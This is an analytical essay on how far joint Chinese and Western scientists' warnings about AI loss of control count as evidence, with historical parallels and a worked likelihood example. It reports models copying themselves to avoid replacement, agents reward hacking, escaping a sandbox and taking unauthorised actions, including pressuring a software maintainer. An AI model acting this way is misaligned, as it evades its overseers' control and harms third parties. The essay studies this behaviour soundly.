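Beijing's conduct does not fit well with the theory that Chinese scientists, or officials who encouraged them, spread alarm about AI to slow the American laboratories and help China catch up. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pushed hard to discuss AI safety and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials became willing to talk once they saw little disadvantage in it. Sheehan's impression before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 was that the Americans were again the ones raising the subject.

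The timing of China's official warnings also counts against the idea that they are meant to slow a leader. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and paid it more attention as those models approached the best American ones. If the aim were to slow a leader, the warnings should have been loudest when China was furthest behind.

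The IDAIS demands for registration, audits and red lines would also have restricted Chinese developers, because they were meant to apply in every country. Employees of Chinese companies signed some of the statements. A wish to slow American rivals is a more plausible explanation for the superintelligence statement, since a ban would have affected the leading American companies first. It is also a plausible reason for the state press to blame accidents on American recklessness. But blaming a rival is different from persuading it to stop, and the press did not welcome Amodei's offer to slow down.

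### Status

Elmgren takes more seriously a third explanation, that some Chinese experts may speak or publish on AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technical thinkers. He finds this more likely for experts whose interest is newer and less substantial.

By that standard, it is a poor explanation for Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, or for Yao, who already had a Turing Award. It is a better one for some of the fourteen Chinese signatories who joined only one of the first four IDAIS statements. An invitation to sign beside Bengio and Hinton is flattering, and few people would refuse it over a claim hedged with "may". The lists don't show which of the fourteen this describes, and several may have thought about the subject for years without publishing anything.

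The Chinese state has a similar motive. Lu argues that a country wanting to lead on AI must engage with the concerns other countries share, as well as show what its technology can do. That helps explain why officials gave the scientists a platform from 2025 onwards.

Western scientists want status too, so adding Chinese names to a statement does little to rule out the possibility that scientists signed it for status. But people who care about their reputation won't sign something that colleagues they respect would find ridiculous. Even a signature given for status is therefore evidence that the claim had become respectable, though not that it is true.

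### Hype and self-interest in the West

Critics often call Western warnings hype, because a company that says its product is dangerous also makes it sound powerful. Their other main charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

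The *Global Times* was blunter, pointing out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason to discount what their executives say, even though the newspaper has interests of its own. An executive's warning could be sincere, but it could also help the company whether or not it is true.

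The charges apply much less to the IDAIS signatories. Hardly any of them worked for a Western AI company, and academics were the largest group. But academics also have something to gain. The Ditchley and Beijing signatories asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and many of them do safety research. Chinese safety researchers would benefit from that as much as Western ones, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards funding safety research. Support from people who mainly work on other subjects, such as Yao, who works on the theory of computation, is better evidence against that bias.

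### Washington's changing tone

An American who signed a joint warning in 2023 or 2024 broadly agreed with the White House, which wanted to discuss AI safety with Beijing. The change of administration in January 2025 put such signers at odds with the White House. According to Gewirtz, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, and talks with China about it became impossible because the United States did not want them.

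The mood changed again in spring 2026, when Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Gewirtz thinks this persuaded the administration that the dangers were no longer theoretical. But the new attitude wavered. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "hoax" in September, then announced in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

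The Shanghai statement of July 2025 came at the least favourable time for Americans to sign. Their government was scornful of concern about AI risk, and in March it had put BAAI, the host of the second IDAIS meeting, on a list of organisations that Americans may not supply with technology. The listing did not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact with Chinese laboratories. Even so, eleven people based in the United States signed the statement, as many as had signed the Venice one.

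The American signatories faced mild political pressure not to sign. American professors can usually contradict the White House without losing their jobs, and anyone the political climate had frightened off would be missing from the list. Yao faced the opposite pressure, because by then he had an official role that made signing easier. Both groups signed the same claim, that some existing AI systems can and do undermine human control. A wish to please their own government might explain some of the Chinese signatures, but it can't explain the American ones.

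## Experiments done separately in China and the West

If Chinese and Western teams have each found the same dangerous behaviour in AI systems, their results could support the joint statements better than more signatures would. Politics and friendship can influence whether a scientist signs a statement, but they have much less influence on what an AI system does in a laboratory test.

### A second result and a second signature

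Suppose a chemist finds lead in a town's water. A colleague reads her report and signs a letter calling the water unsafe, while a rival collects and tests fresh samples. If the water was clean and her sample had been contaminated, the rival would probably have found no lead, but the colleague would probably have signed anyway because he couldn't have detected the error from her report. If the rival had a 90 per cent chance of finding lead in unsafe water and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting it in clean water, his result has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the colleague would have signed 90 per cent of the time with unsafe water and 60 per cent of the time with clean water, his signature has a ratio of 1.5.

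Sceptics can also repeat an experiment, change one condition and see whether the result disappears, which they can't do with a signature on a joint statement.

If a Chinese team and a Western team use the same flawed method, both will get the same false result. Teams that find nothing may not publish, so readers see mostly positive results. The experiments on both sides also test only whether AI systems behave dangerously, so they can't establish how much harm that behavior would cause.

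A second team can test the same AI model to check the first team's work, or a different model to see whether the behaviour is widespread. Chinese and Western researchers have done both.

### Self-replication

The best-known Chinese experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024, Fudan researchers reported that systems built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen could make working copies of themselves. The Llama system succeeded in half of its trials and the Qwen system in nine out of ten. By March 2025 the team had tested 32 systems, and 11 of them could copy themselves.

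The Fudan researchers wrote that AI had crossed a red line, and the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had included unapproved self-replication in their list of red lines nine months earlier. But in the main trials, the researchers told the systems to copy themselves and ran them on computers where the model's files were already accessible. The team also reported in March that some systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions. Its success rates, though, measure how well systems can copy themselves under easy conditions, not how often they would do so unasked.

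Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set a harder task in April 2025. It divided self-replication into steps, such as obtaining computing power, getting the model's files and keeping the copy running. It found that leading models could manage many of the steps, but concluded that no model was yet a credible threat. The British and Chinese teams agree that models can do simple copying, but differ over whether that is enough to worry about.

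The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested more directly whether models would copy themselves without being told to. AI Safety in China describes the 2025 study, in which researchers put 21 models into two invented situations. In one, demand on a service suddenly rose, and in the other, the model's computing resources were cut. The researchers recorded whether each model noticed a problem, formed an intention to replicate, made a copy and checked that the copy worked. Over half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

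The main weakness is that copying may be a sensible response to both situations. A human engineer might well start another copy of an overloaded service, so some of the models may have been overdoing their job rather than evading anyone.

The closest Western finding comes from Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. In December 2024, it reported that some American models tried to copy what they took to be their own files to another computer after learning, in a staged scenario, that their developers would replace them. Apollo and the Shanghai laboratory therefore agree that some models will copy themselves without being asked. In both cases, the researchers had built a situation that gave the model a reason to do so.

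### Abilities and safeguards over time

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a broader evaluation of seven kinds of danger, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each, the researchers set a red line, at which developers should suspend work on a model or withdraw it, and a lower yellow line as an early warning. None of the models crossed a red line. Two institutions in the same city had studied self-replication within a few months of each other, and only Fudan judged that AI had passed an acceptable limit.

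The Shanghai laboratory also found no model above even the yellow line for hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sounds more worrying. AISI's testers found that models could complete only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, but began in 2025 to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require ten years of human experience. Models could also finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. The results may be compatible, because the Shanghai researchers reported whether each model had crossed a line, while AISI reported how much models had improved.

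Concordia AI, a consultancy that connects Chinese and Western researchers, tracks AI risk with a "risk index", which combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that over a year the highest index on record rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for hacking and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Concordia AI tests both American and Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores.

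The consultancy's 2026 results were more alarming. In May, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A 50 per cent rise in the index doesn't mean that anything has become 50 per cent more likely. Changes to the tests may also account for part of the rise, since a new version of the platform was launched in July, before the August results. Concordia AI and AISI agree that dangerous abilities are growing. But Concordia AI's headline about loss of control could reflect developers' failure to improve their safeguards rather than worse behaviour by any model.

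### What the state's testers publish

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests whether Chinese models are safe to use. In July 2025 it released results for fifteen models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that these were tests of models that write code, and that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. In one example, the rate at which a Chinese model produced harmful content rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke it, but outsiders can't repeat the test because CAICT didn't name the model.

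CAICT had published hardly anything on loss of control by early 2026. That February, it added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its test list, but AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In the first results, which were for AI agents that run on personal devices, the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

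British and American government testers found something similar in a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when testers told it to. Testers in rival countries therefore agree that some Chinese models have weak safeguards, which supports the London statement's warning about people misusing AI. The finding has little bearing on whether AI would escape control, because the model was following instructions.

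### Agents that cheat at DeepSeek

The most useful Chinese evidence on control comes from engineers who were not studying it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's system for running sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which AI agents practise tasks. The paper lists more than 130 authors, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Thorbecke picked out the paper's remark that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

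DeepSeek's engineers had many chances to observe agents misbehaving, since one unit of their system runs about three million sandboxes a day, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*. Agents sometimes got answers in ways the engineers had not intended, which made the training and test results invalid. The engineers added controls but concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all misbehaviour. 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek最新智能体论文*, adds that some agents damaged the environment itself, and that ordinary mistakes could also cause system failures. In a separate report on a new model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers write that they "frequently" see agents attempt reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly.

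These observations did not come from a controlled experiment, and "frequently" does not specify a rate. But the engineers had no theory about loss of control to defend. Nobody from DeepSeek signed any of the first three IDAIS statements, and 刘 reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason not to call its own agents untrustworthy. The remark did help DeepSeek explain why it needed such an elaborate system, but it is hard to attribute these observations to Western donors, Bostrom's book or a wish to be associated with Bengio.

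The closest Western finding is more serious. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, in ten of the runs, that targeted real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused.

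Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something unauthorised in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed the situation was real. The switched-off filters may help explain why Claude models had scored so well on Concordia AI's index, although those scores were also for older models.

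According to AISI, the agents did these things to complete the task. The same explanation fits DeepSeek's agents, which also took unapproved routes to a goal. The two organisations therefore agree about the kind of behaviour, though cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

### Eric Xu's explanation for the difference

On 17 September 2026 a reporter asked Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, about American calls for a slowdown. Xu replied that American developers had "massive computing power" and might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports that he thought Chinese companies might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development and safety. He also said that most Chinese models are open-source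 and their progress is relatively transparent, according to Huawei's own transcript, which IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) summarises.

Xu has a commercial interest in faster development because Huawei is China's main supplier of AI computing equipment. But he also said that day that Huawei could not meet existing demand. People without a commercial interest have made the same observation as Xu. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that staff at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster.

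Foreign tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, allow a partial check. The model's benchmark results rivalled those of the best American models, but UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind them in hacking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the most serious kind of software attack, in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
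| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

The testers call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. But the gap is large, and it supports Xu's premise that Chinese models were less capable, at least at hacking.

They may still have shown worrying behaviour. In August an American security company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment designed by AISI. Unlike American models in earlier incidents, it did not try to break into other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the result is disputed, partly over how the environment was configured. If the testers had left it partly open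 by mistake, the incident would be better evidence about their work than about the model.

Together with DeepSeek's account, this suggests that Xu was about half right. Chinese developers can already observe agents that cheat and perhaps agents that leave their test environments, but the most serious known cases involve American models. This may be because dangerous behaviour increases with ability, as Xu implies, or because American companies look harder and publish more. In the week of Xu's remark, OpenAI promised to disclose unexpected model behaviour regularly, while CAICT was still keeping most of its results anonymous. To separate the two explanations, one team would have to give Chinese and American models the same test of behaviour. AISI and its American partner have done this for hacking ability but, as far as is publicly known, not for unauthorised actions.

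Xu's remark also affects how to interpret the Chinese signatures on the Shanghai claim that some existing systems undermine human control. If the clearest cases came from American models, the Chinese signatories, like their Western colleagues, were relying largely on American reports. DeepSeek's observations are more valuable because they are a Chinese company's findings about its own model.

### How separate the experiments are

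| Chinese work | Closest Western finding | Do they agree? | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan on self-replication | AISI's step-by-step tests | On simple copying, but not on how serious it is | The idea for the test |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory on copying without instructions | Apollo Research's staged scenarios | Yes, broadly | Artificial situations that invite copying |
| Concordia AI's risk indices | AISI on trends | On growing abilities | American models among those tested |
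| CAICT on unsafe tasks | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | On weak safeguards | Hard to tell, because CAICT names few models |
| DeepSeek on cheating agents | AISI on unauthorised actions | On the kind of behaviour, but not its severity | Similar ways of training agents |

The teams are mostly separate, but their methods overlap more. In early 2023, well before Fudan's work, the American group now called METR was testing whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory based its seven categories on a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities used WMDP, an American test, to measure how well a method made models forget hazardous knowledge. DeepSeek trained its new model partly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming software.

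Researchers in China and the United States did some of this work together. AI Safety in China describes a study of AI models that design proteins, in which up to 70 per cent of attempts to get past the safety filters succeeded. The team came from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton. Their result may be sound, but it is one finding, not a Chinese finding that confirms an American one.

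The overlap between Chinese and Western tests may grow. Zhou Bowen, who now chairs a working group on AI safety at China's main standards body, has suggested that countries recognise one another's test results. That would save developers trouble and help governments compare models. But testers would probably have to adopt similar methods first, and a flaw in those methods would then distort every country's results.

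Although the experiments were not completely separate, their results rule out some explanations that signatures on joint statements cannot. American companies could not have invented the behaviour to make their products sound powerful, since DeepSeek found some of it in its own models. Nor can it be a quirk of one model or a mistake by one team. The experiments are a weaker answer to the complaint that researchers build artificial situations and then report that models respond to them. DeepSeek's observations are the best Chinese answer to that complaint, because its engineers were trying to stop agents from cheating.

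All these models also learn from much of the same text by similar methods, which could be why they misbehave in similar ways. This overlap hardly matters for a claim about present systems, because the behaviour is real whatever causes it. It matters more for forecasts, since developers may train future systems differently.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Together, the experiments give good support to a modest version of the Shanghai claim, that some AI agents break rules to reach a goal in some conditions and developers can't reliably prevent it. They give weaker support to the claim that systems tend to undermine human control as an end in itself, because most of the agents were trying to finish a task that human control was obstructing. A determined system could do harm for either reason, but when an agent is only trying to finish a task, a developer can sometimes fix the problem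 with clearer instructions or a better-designed task.

For the forecast of human extinction to come true, AI systems would also have to become much more capable, keep misbehaving outside tests, avoid detection, and do harm that people could not stop or reverse. None of the experiments tests that whole sequence, and some of the evidence counts against the forecast. AISI's staff, for example, contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. But some of the behaviour had started three days earlier, and because nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, staff learned of the incident from a general security alarm.

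Someone who expects AI to escape control would predict early signs like these, but so would someone who thinks AI is ordinary faulty software that engineers will gradually fix. The findings are therefore much weaker evidence for the forecast that AI will escape control than for the claim about present systems. They also count against the view that such behaviour could not happen.

In a December 2025 lecture summarised by AI Safety in China, Ya-Qin Zhang warned that deception by models was becoming more prominent and that agents would create risks nobody could predict. But he also thought that truly autonomous AI with general human-level abilities was still 15 to 20 years away.

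## Earlier warnings signed across political divides

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will escape human control. But scientists from rival countries have issued joint warnings before, about nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate change, and enough time has passed to examine how they came to agree and whether they were right.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice meeting, presents IDAIS as a successor to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests.

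The conferences grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it a few months earlier, shortly before he died. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which nine others also signed, warned that nuclear weapons "threaten the continued existence of mankind". Russell and Einstein wanted a politically balanced list of signatories, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie signed, but nobody from the Soviet Union did.

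Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. Lüscher reports in *Party, Peers, Publicity* that Skobel'tsyn sent a cautiously positive reply, approved by the party leadership, but asked to meet and edit the text first. Russell published it before they could meet.

Skobel'tsyn had reason for caution. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, had said that nuclear war would mean "the destruction of world civilization". Within weeks his rivals made him retreat to the position that such a war would ruin only capitalism (Goure 1985, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*). After Malenkov fell from power in 1955, the party journal attacked his original statement. A Soviet scientist who signed the manifesto that summer would have contradicted the party, so the signature would have been unusually good evidence of sincere concern.

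The first Pugwash conference met in July 1957 at Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Eaton, an American businessman, paid for several of the early meetings. The Soviet Communist Party had decided that Pugwash was useful by the time Soviet scientists took part, and its leadership approved a delegation of four. One of the four was officially a translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

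Before the second conference, in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of directives telling them to stress that fallout from weapons tests could cause cancer and genetic damage, and to insist that peaceful nuclear installations were no danger to health. The warning about fallout was reasonable, although scientists disagreed about the effects of low doses. The reassurance ignored accidents and radioactive waste, as Lüscher points out. Because the delegates had instructions to make both claims, their agreement could not have helped a listener tell the better claim from the worse one.

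In August 1957, on the Communist Party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists backed Moscow's latest proposal to halt nuclear tests without requiring inspections. They would probably have signed whether or not the proposal was sound, so their signatures together had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov thought Soviet delegates were still not free 25 years later. In a 1982 letter quoted in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, he called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". China's government also controlled its Pugwash delegation, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

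Soviet delegates attended Pugwash on assignment, but Americans who went took some political risk. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* describes how several Americans withdrew from a conference planned for Moscow in 1960 because they feared attacks at home during the presidential election. Their withdrawal forced the organisers to postpone the conference.

Even so, the Soviet delegates did more than recite their instructions. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led them, passed American ideas on to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 American scientists argued to their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would not work against a determined opponent. Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the American case for limiting such defences, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The two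 governments agreed to limit them in 1972. People who change their minds after hearing the reasons give better evidence than people who agreed from the start, although in this case they came to agree mainly on a policy.

Historians disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Sachse thinks personal contacts made there helped keep efforts towards a test ban alive until the treaty of August 1963. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, warns that Pugwash is hard to study because of its private conferences and complicated structure.

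Even if the manifesto influenced a treaty, that would not show it was true. Both superpowers had separate evidence, from their own tests, of what a hydrogen bomb could do. The claim that a nuclear war could end humanity went further, and it remains untested because nobody has fought such a war.

### Nuclear winter

The nuclear winter debate of the 1980s is the closest parallel to the joint statements on AI. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests and cities could block out much of the sun after a nuclear war. A year later, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated the effect on the climate in a study known by their initials, TTAPS. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

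Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, announced similar results the same year. Sagan publicly thanked Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation", and Soviet writers also stressed that the two sides had worked separately.

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov acknowledged in their paper, which Goure quotes, that they had taken their atmospheric model from the American Mintz–Arakawa model, which the RAND Corporation had documented in 1971. They combined it with a model of the upper ocean. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment since declassified, adds that Aleksandrov had obtained two versions of an American climate model on visits to the United States. Part of his task there was to develop a program that slower Soviet computers could run. The Soviet code was therefore probably a simplified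 adaptation rather than an exact copy.

The figures they fed into the model were also American or West European. Aleksandrov was the only Soviet scientist at the closed meeting in Massachusetts in April 1983 where the TTAPS group first presented its work. He and Stenchikov took their war scenario from an early TTAPS draft and drew on Crutzen and Birks for the fires. When Goure asked that August why the Soviets were not providing their own data, Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet effort, answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way."

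The Soviet team also made a serious mistake, which Goure (1986) explains in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*. Smoke and dust absorb some sunlight and scatter the rest, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. TTAPS had given a single figure for both effects. The Soviet team treated all of it as absorption, which was like putting about a billion tonnes of smoke into the air instead of the 225 million that TTAPS had assumed.

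This mistake may have created much of the agreement. TTAPS had calculated temperatures for a single column of air and ignored the warmth of the oceans. Later studies that included the oceans found a drop of around 10°C, compared with up to 30°C in TTAPS. The Soviet model also included the oceans, so with the right figures it would probably have shown that TTAPS had exaggerated the cooling. Instead, the error hid the difference, and people took the result as confirmation. Stenchikov and an East German colleague published milder results in 1985, but Soviet authors went on using the old ones.

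The CIA called the Soviet work "more replication than verification". It judged that Moscow's main interest was political, and that the Soviets hoped to use Western scientists to convince Western publics, and eventually their leaders, that the United States should reduce its arsenal. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists presented nuclear winter as certain in public but admitted in private that great uncertainties remained. Velikhov was well placed to help such a campaign. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, a former colleague recalls him encouraging the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko to sign letters to Sagan.

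American intelligence agencies had their own reasons to belittle Soviet science, and Goure was writing for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. The CIA also noted that some Western scientists would consider the Soviet research original. But the evidence that the Soviets had borrowed the model comes from their own paper. Richard Turco, lead author on the TTAPS study, had good reason to welcome a real confirmation of its findings, yet he was one of the harshest critics and called the Soviet model "a very weak piece of work".

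A second Soviet team worked slightly more independently. Georgi Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics, calculated the cooling separately, using a model they developed from their own research on dust storms on Mars. But the TTAPS study had also grown out of work on Martian dust, and Golitsyn and Ginzburg too took their smoke figures from Crutzen and Birks.

Smoke was the greatest source of uncertainty, and the Soviet Union could have contributed new data on it. Sagan asked his Soviet colleagues for measurements of debris from their atmospheric bomb tests and of smoke from large Soviet fires, but they never supplied the measurements.

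Better support came from the Defense Nuclear Agency, which had no wish to find a problem. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the agency warned of "atmospheric trauma" in a February 1984 briefing, and American officials predicted severe disruption of food supplies in a 1988 study. The agency's job was to help the United States prepare for nuclear war, so political pressure is a poor explanation for its warning. However, the agency may still have relied on some of the same smoke estimates as everyone else.

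Later climate models have supported the Americans' central claim. Coupe and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, simulated a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot high into the atmosphere. Their model divided the atmosphere into 66 layers, compared with two in Aleksandrov's. They compared their results with a 2007 simulation that used a different model, and in both, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

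Even these two simulations are not fully independent. Stenchikov, who had moved to an American university, worked on the 2007 one, and both began with the same amount of soot. They therefore support the claim that this much soot would cause a nuclear winter, but they can't show that a war would produce that much, and researchers still disagree about whether it would. They also don't support Aleksandrov's most extreme claim, that a war of only 100 megatons would wipe out humanity or leave it worse off than in prehistoric times.

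The original warning now looks largely right about the climate, although the Soviet confirmation was almost worthless as evidence. Someone who noticed the borrowing in 1983 should have ignored the Soviet result, but would have been wrong to conclude that nuclear winter was a myth.

### The academies' statement on climate change

In June 2005 the national science academies of the G8 countries, Brazil, China and India called on governments to act on global warming. The Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005) introduces their joint statement. Lu Yongxiang, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it for China. The academies said that the world was warming significantly and that human activity had probably caused most of the recent rise in temperature.

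As evidence of warming, the statement lists rising air and subsurface ocean temperatures, higher sea levels and shrinking glaciers. These measurements can go wrong in different ways. Weather stations may show false warming if cities grow up around them, for example, but a city can't warm the deep ocean or melt a distant glacier. Attributing the warming to human activity requires more theory, including climate models that share some assumptions, so the evidence for the cause was less varied than the evidence for the warming.

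The academies still had a good deal in common. They signed a single text, timed for a G8 summit in Scotland, and had all read much the same research. Their signatures are also weak evidence of what individual scientists thought, since an academy's president can sign while some members disagree.

Political pressure differed from country to country. A policy analyst told the Mail & Guardian that President George W. Bush's administration preferred to emphasise the uncertainty, but the American academy signed anyway. China worried that richer countries would use climate change as a reason to limit its growth. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS joins science academies across the world* (2005), the signatories asked governments to recognise developing countries' "legitimate development rights". This clause made it easier for Lu to sign, so the American signature is better evidence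 of scientists resisting their government.

The world has continued to warm since 2005. Three years after the first statement, the same academies, joined by those of Mexico and South Africa, urged leaders to commit to halving global emissions by 2050 (Royal Society, *Climate change adaptation and the transition to a low carbon society*, 2008). This demand was stronger, but the repeated signatures were hardly new evidence of warming.

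### Why the climate agreement was better founded

| Case | What the two sides shared | Political pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein and Pugwash | Meetings, and at first an American donor | Moscow instructed its delegates, while anti-communism discouraged Americans | Some influence on treaties, but the threat to human survival is untested |
| Nuclear winter | An American model, war scenarios and smoke estimates | Moscow wanted alarm, and the Pentagon had no reason to welcome it | Later models support severe cooling, but the amount of soot is disputed |
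| Climate change | One text and the same published research | Washington stressed uncertainty, and Beijing defended its right to develop | Warming has continued |

All three warnings had eminent scientific backers and support on both sides of a political divide. They differed in whether anyone could have discovered a mistake. Evidence from oceans and glaciers would probably have revealed serious errors in the air temperature records, but the Soviet model would have repeated any error in the American smoke estimates of 1983.

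Political freedom seems to have mattered less than the evidence behind a statement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was a state institution in 2005, as the Soviet Academy had been in 1983, but the evidence for warming came from many countries and did not depend on what the Chinese academy was free to say. A lack of freedom matters more when the only new evidence is a scientist's opinion, as it usually was at Pugwash.

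The joint statements on AI contain claims of both kinds. The claim that some existing systems undermine human control is closer to the climate case, because DeepSeek's engineers and Western testers, working separately, saw agents break rules, though they have far fewer observations than climate scientists had. The forecast that AI will escape control is closer to the 1983 forecast of nuclear winter, because Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen took much of their argument from Bostrom, much as Aleksandrov took his model and smoke estimates from the West.

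### Why three cases can't give a success rate

Counting the warnings that came true doesn't show how reliable joint statements are, because these three are famous and people tend to forget warnings about dangers that never appeared. The two nuclear cases also overlap, and nobody can properly judge either of them without a nuclear war. If a warning persuades governments to prevent a disaster, the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

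Three cases would be too few even if someone had picked them at random. If only half of all such warnings were right, three random ones would still all be right one time in eight.

A likelihood ratio also depends on how often scientists from rival countries jointly warn of dangers that aren't real. None of these three cases is a clear false alarm, so they can't be used to estimate that rate. To estimate it, a historian would have to list proposed dangers without regard to whether they proved real, and then check which had led to a joint warning.

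## Putting numbers on a joint statement

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk from advanced AI is serious, and then learns that scientists in China and the West have both endorsed a warning about it. A worked example can show how much the reader should change that estimate. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones, but the arithmetic shows which facts about the signatories matter most.

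### One community

Suppose each community of scientists has evidence about AI that points to danger 80 per cent of the time if the risk is serious, and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. A community endorses the warning whenever its evidence points to danger. Half the time, local bias would make it endorse the warning regardless of the evidence. "Bias" here covers anything that produces an endorsement whether or not the risk is serious, such as a political reward, a wish for status, or organisers who invited only people who already agreed.

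Half the time, then, the community endorses through bias, and the other half it follows its evidence:

P(endorses | serious) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

P(endorses | not serious) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. To apply it, we convert the starting probability into odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which convert back to a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 per cent.

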